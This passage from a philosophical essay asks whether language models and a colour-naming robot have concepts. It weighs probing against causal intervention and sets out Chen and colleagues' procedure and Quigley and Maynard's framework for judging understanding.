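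In *Traces of Meaning and Binding in LLMs*, a talk on concepts in language models, Bau (2026) uses causal tests to ask whether the models represent concepts or only patterns of words. He describes a progression from fragments of text to representations of concepts that don't depend on any particular language. If a model had such a representation of green, both "green" and the French "vert" would activate it, and changing it would affect answers in both languages. That would be hard to explain as repetition of familiar English sentences.

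Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that findings from inside language models make it increasingly hard to maintain that the models merely imitate. But they add that the findings count against this view only when combined with a theory of what understanding is.

The earlier calculation can also include evidence from inspection. Suppose a system has answered only the ordinary questions, so the probability that it has the concept is 21 per cent. If a successful probe is 99 per cent likely with the concept and 90 per cent likely without it, a success raises that probability to only about 22 per cent. If researchers instead change the state and see all the right effects, and this result is 80 per cent likely with the concept and 10 per cent likely without it, the probability rises to about 68 per cent. These figures are also invented,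 but they illustrate why researchers should test the effects of changing the state as well as look for information.

### How to state and check a claim about a machine's concepts

*How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* suggests, without listing criteria for having a concept, that the unusual ways models succeed and fail may draw attention to aspects of human thought that researchers have mostly overlooked but that are essential to what we mean by "concept". For example, if a model explained why nothing can be red and green all over but then described a ball as both, we might decide that applying what one knows matters more to having a concept than being able to state it.

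Chen and colleagues set out a five-step procedure for judging whether a system understands something. The first step is to specify the system, which might be the robot's program alone, the program with a camera and internet access, or the program together with a person who guides it. The second is to specify what the system is supposed to understand. The third is to say whether understanding consists in inner structure, abilities or both, and whether it also requires a certain history or certain feelings. The fourth is to check that the evidence fits the claim, and to narrow the claim if it doesn't. The fifth, which should come only after the others, is to say whether the system understands.

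This procedure might narrow the claim that the robot understands colour to the claim that, with its own camera and in daylight, it applies eleven colour words correctly and draws the usual inferences from them. It won't make people agree about what understanding is. But if two people accept the narrower claim and still disagree about whether the robot has the concept of green, they can see that they disagree about concepts, not about the robot.

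Quigley and Maynard's more detailed framework requires investigators to state, before testing a system, what its words should mean, how they will measure errors and which conditions they will try. The table applies the framework's main questions to the robot.

| What the investigators check | The question for a robot that says "green" |
|---|---|
| Authenticity | Do the mechanisms that connect the word with colours belong to the robot, and did it acquire them by its own learning? |
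| Preservation | Does "green" mean what it should on its own? |
| Faithfulness | Do phrases such as "green cup" mean what they should? Does the mechanism behind them help the robot succeed, and did training keep it for that reason? |
| Robustness | How much does the meaning shift in changed lighting or from a new angle? |
| Compositionality | Does the robot build the meaning of a new phrase from the meanings of its parts? |

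If a technician copied another robot's finished settings into this robot, this robot could pass only a weaker version of the authenticity check. It could pass the stronger version if it learned from the other robot's answers, because its own learning would have determined its settings. But Quigley and Maynard say that even passing the stronger version leaves open whether a system understands anything.

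The hardest thing to establish is why training kept a mechanism. Quigley and Maynard couldn't determine this even for their own small agent, because switching a mechanism off shows what it does now, not why training kept it. They suggest investigating this by training similar systems with different rewards. The reason matters a good deal to followers of Millikan and Dretske, who think that what a state is about depends on what it was selected or learned to do.

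The framework also can't show that the investigators chose the right standard. A robot may do well by their standard only because they assumed that its words mean what the same words mean in English. Quigley and Maynard mention that Yélî Dnye, a language of Papua New Guinea that describes colours by reference to objects, calls for its own standard. Their framework makes the choice of standard visible, so others can object to it or repeat the test with a different standard.

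### What inspection leaves open

Information can be present in a system without affecting what it does. Chen and colleagues give the example of a woman who often misapplies Newton's law of gravitation, even though scientists find that her brain encodes it. We might hesitate to say that she understands the law. Likewise, a robot could have an inner state that perfectly distinguishes green from blue, while its speech and arm movements depend on a cruder signal.

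Changing the state would expose this, but such experiments can also mislead. Quigley and Maynard point out that when researchers disable one mechanism, another may take over its function. The robot might then behave as before, even though it normally relies on the disabled mechanism, and an engineer could wrongly conclude that the state had nothing to do with colour.

Researchers also haven't identified a brain state that everyone with the human concept of green has and everyone without it lacks, so they have no such state to compare with the robot's. Even if they found one, it might reflect how human brains work rather than what the concept requires, as Block's Martians suggest. An engineer might therefore find a state in the robot that responds to green surfaces, guides the arm and leads the robot to infer that a lime isn't red, and still not know whether it amounts to the human concept.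 To decide that, she would need an account of what it is to have the concept, and philosophers don't agree on one.
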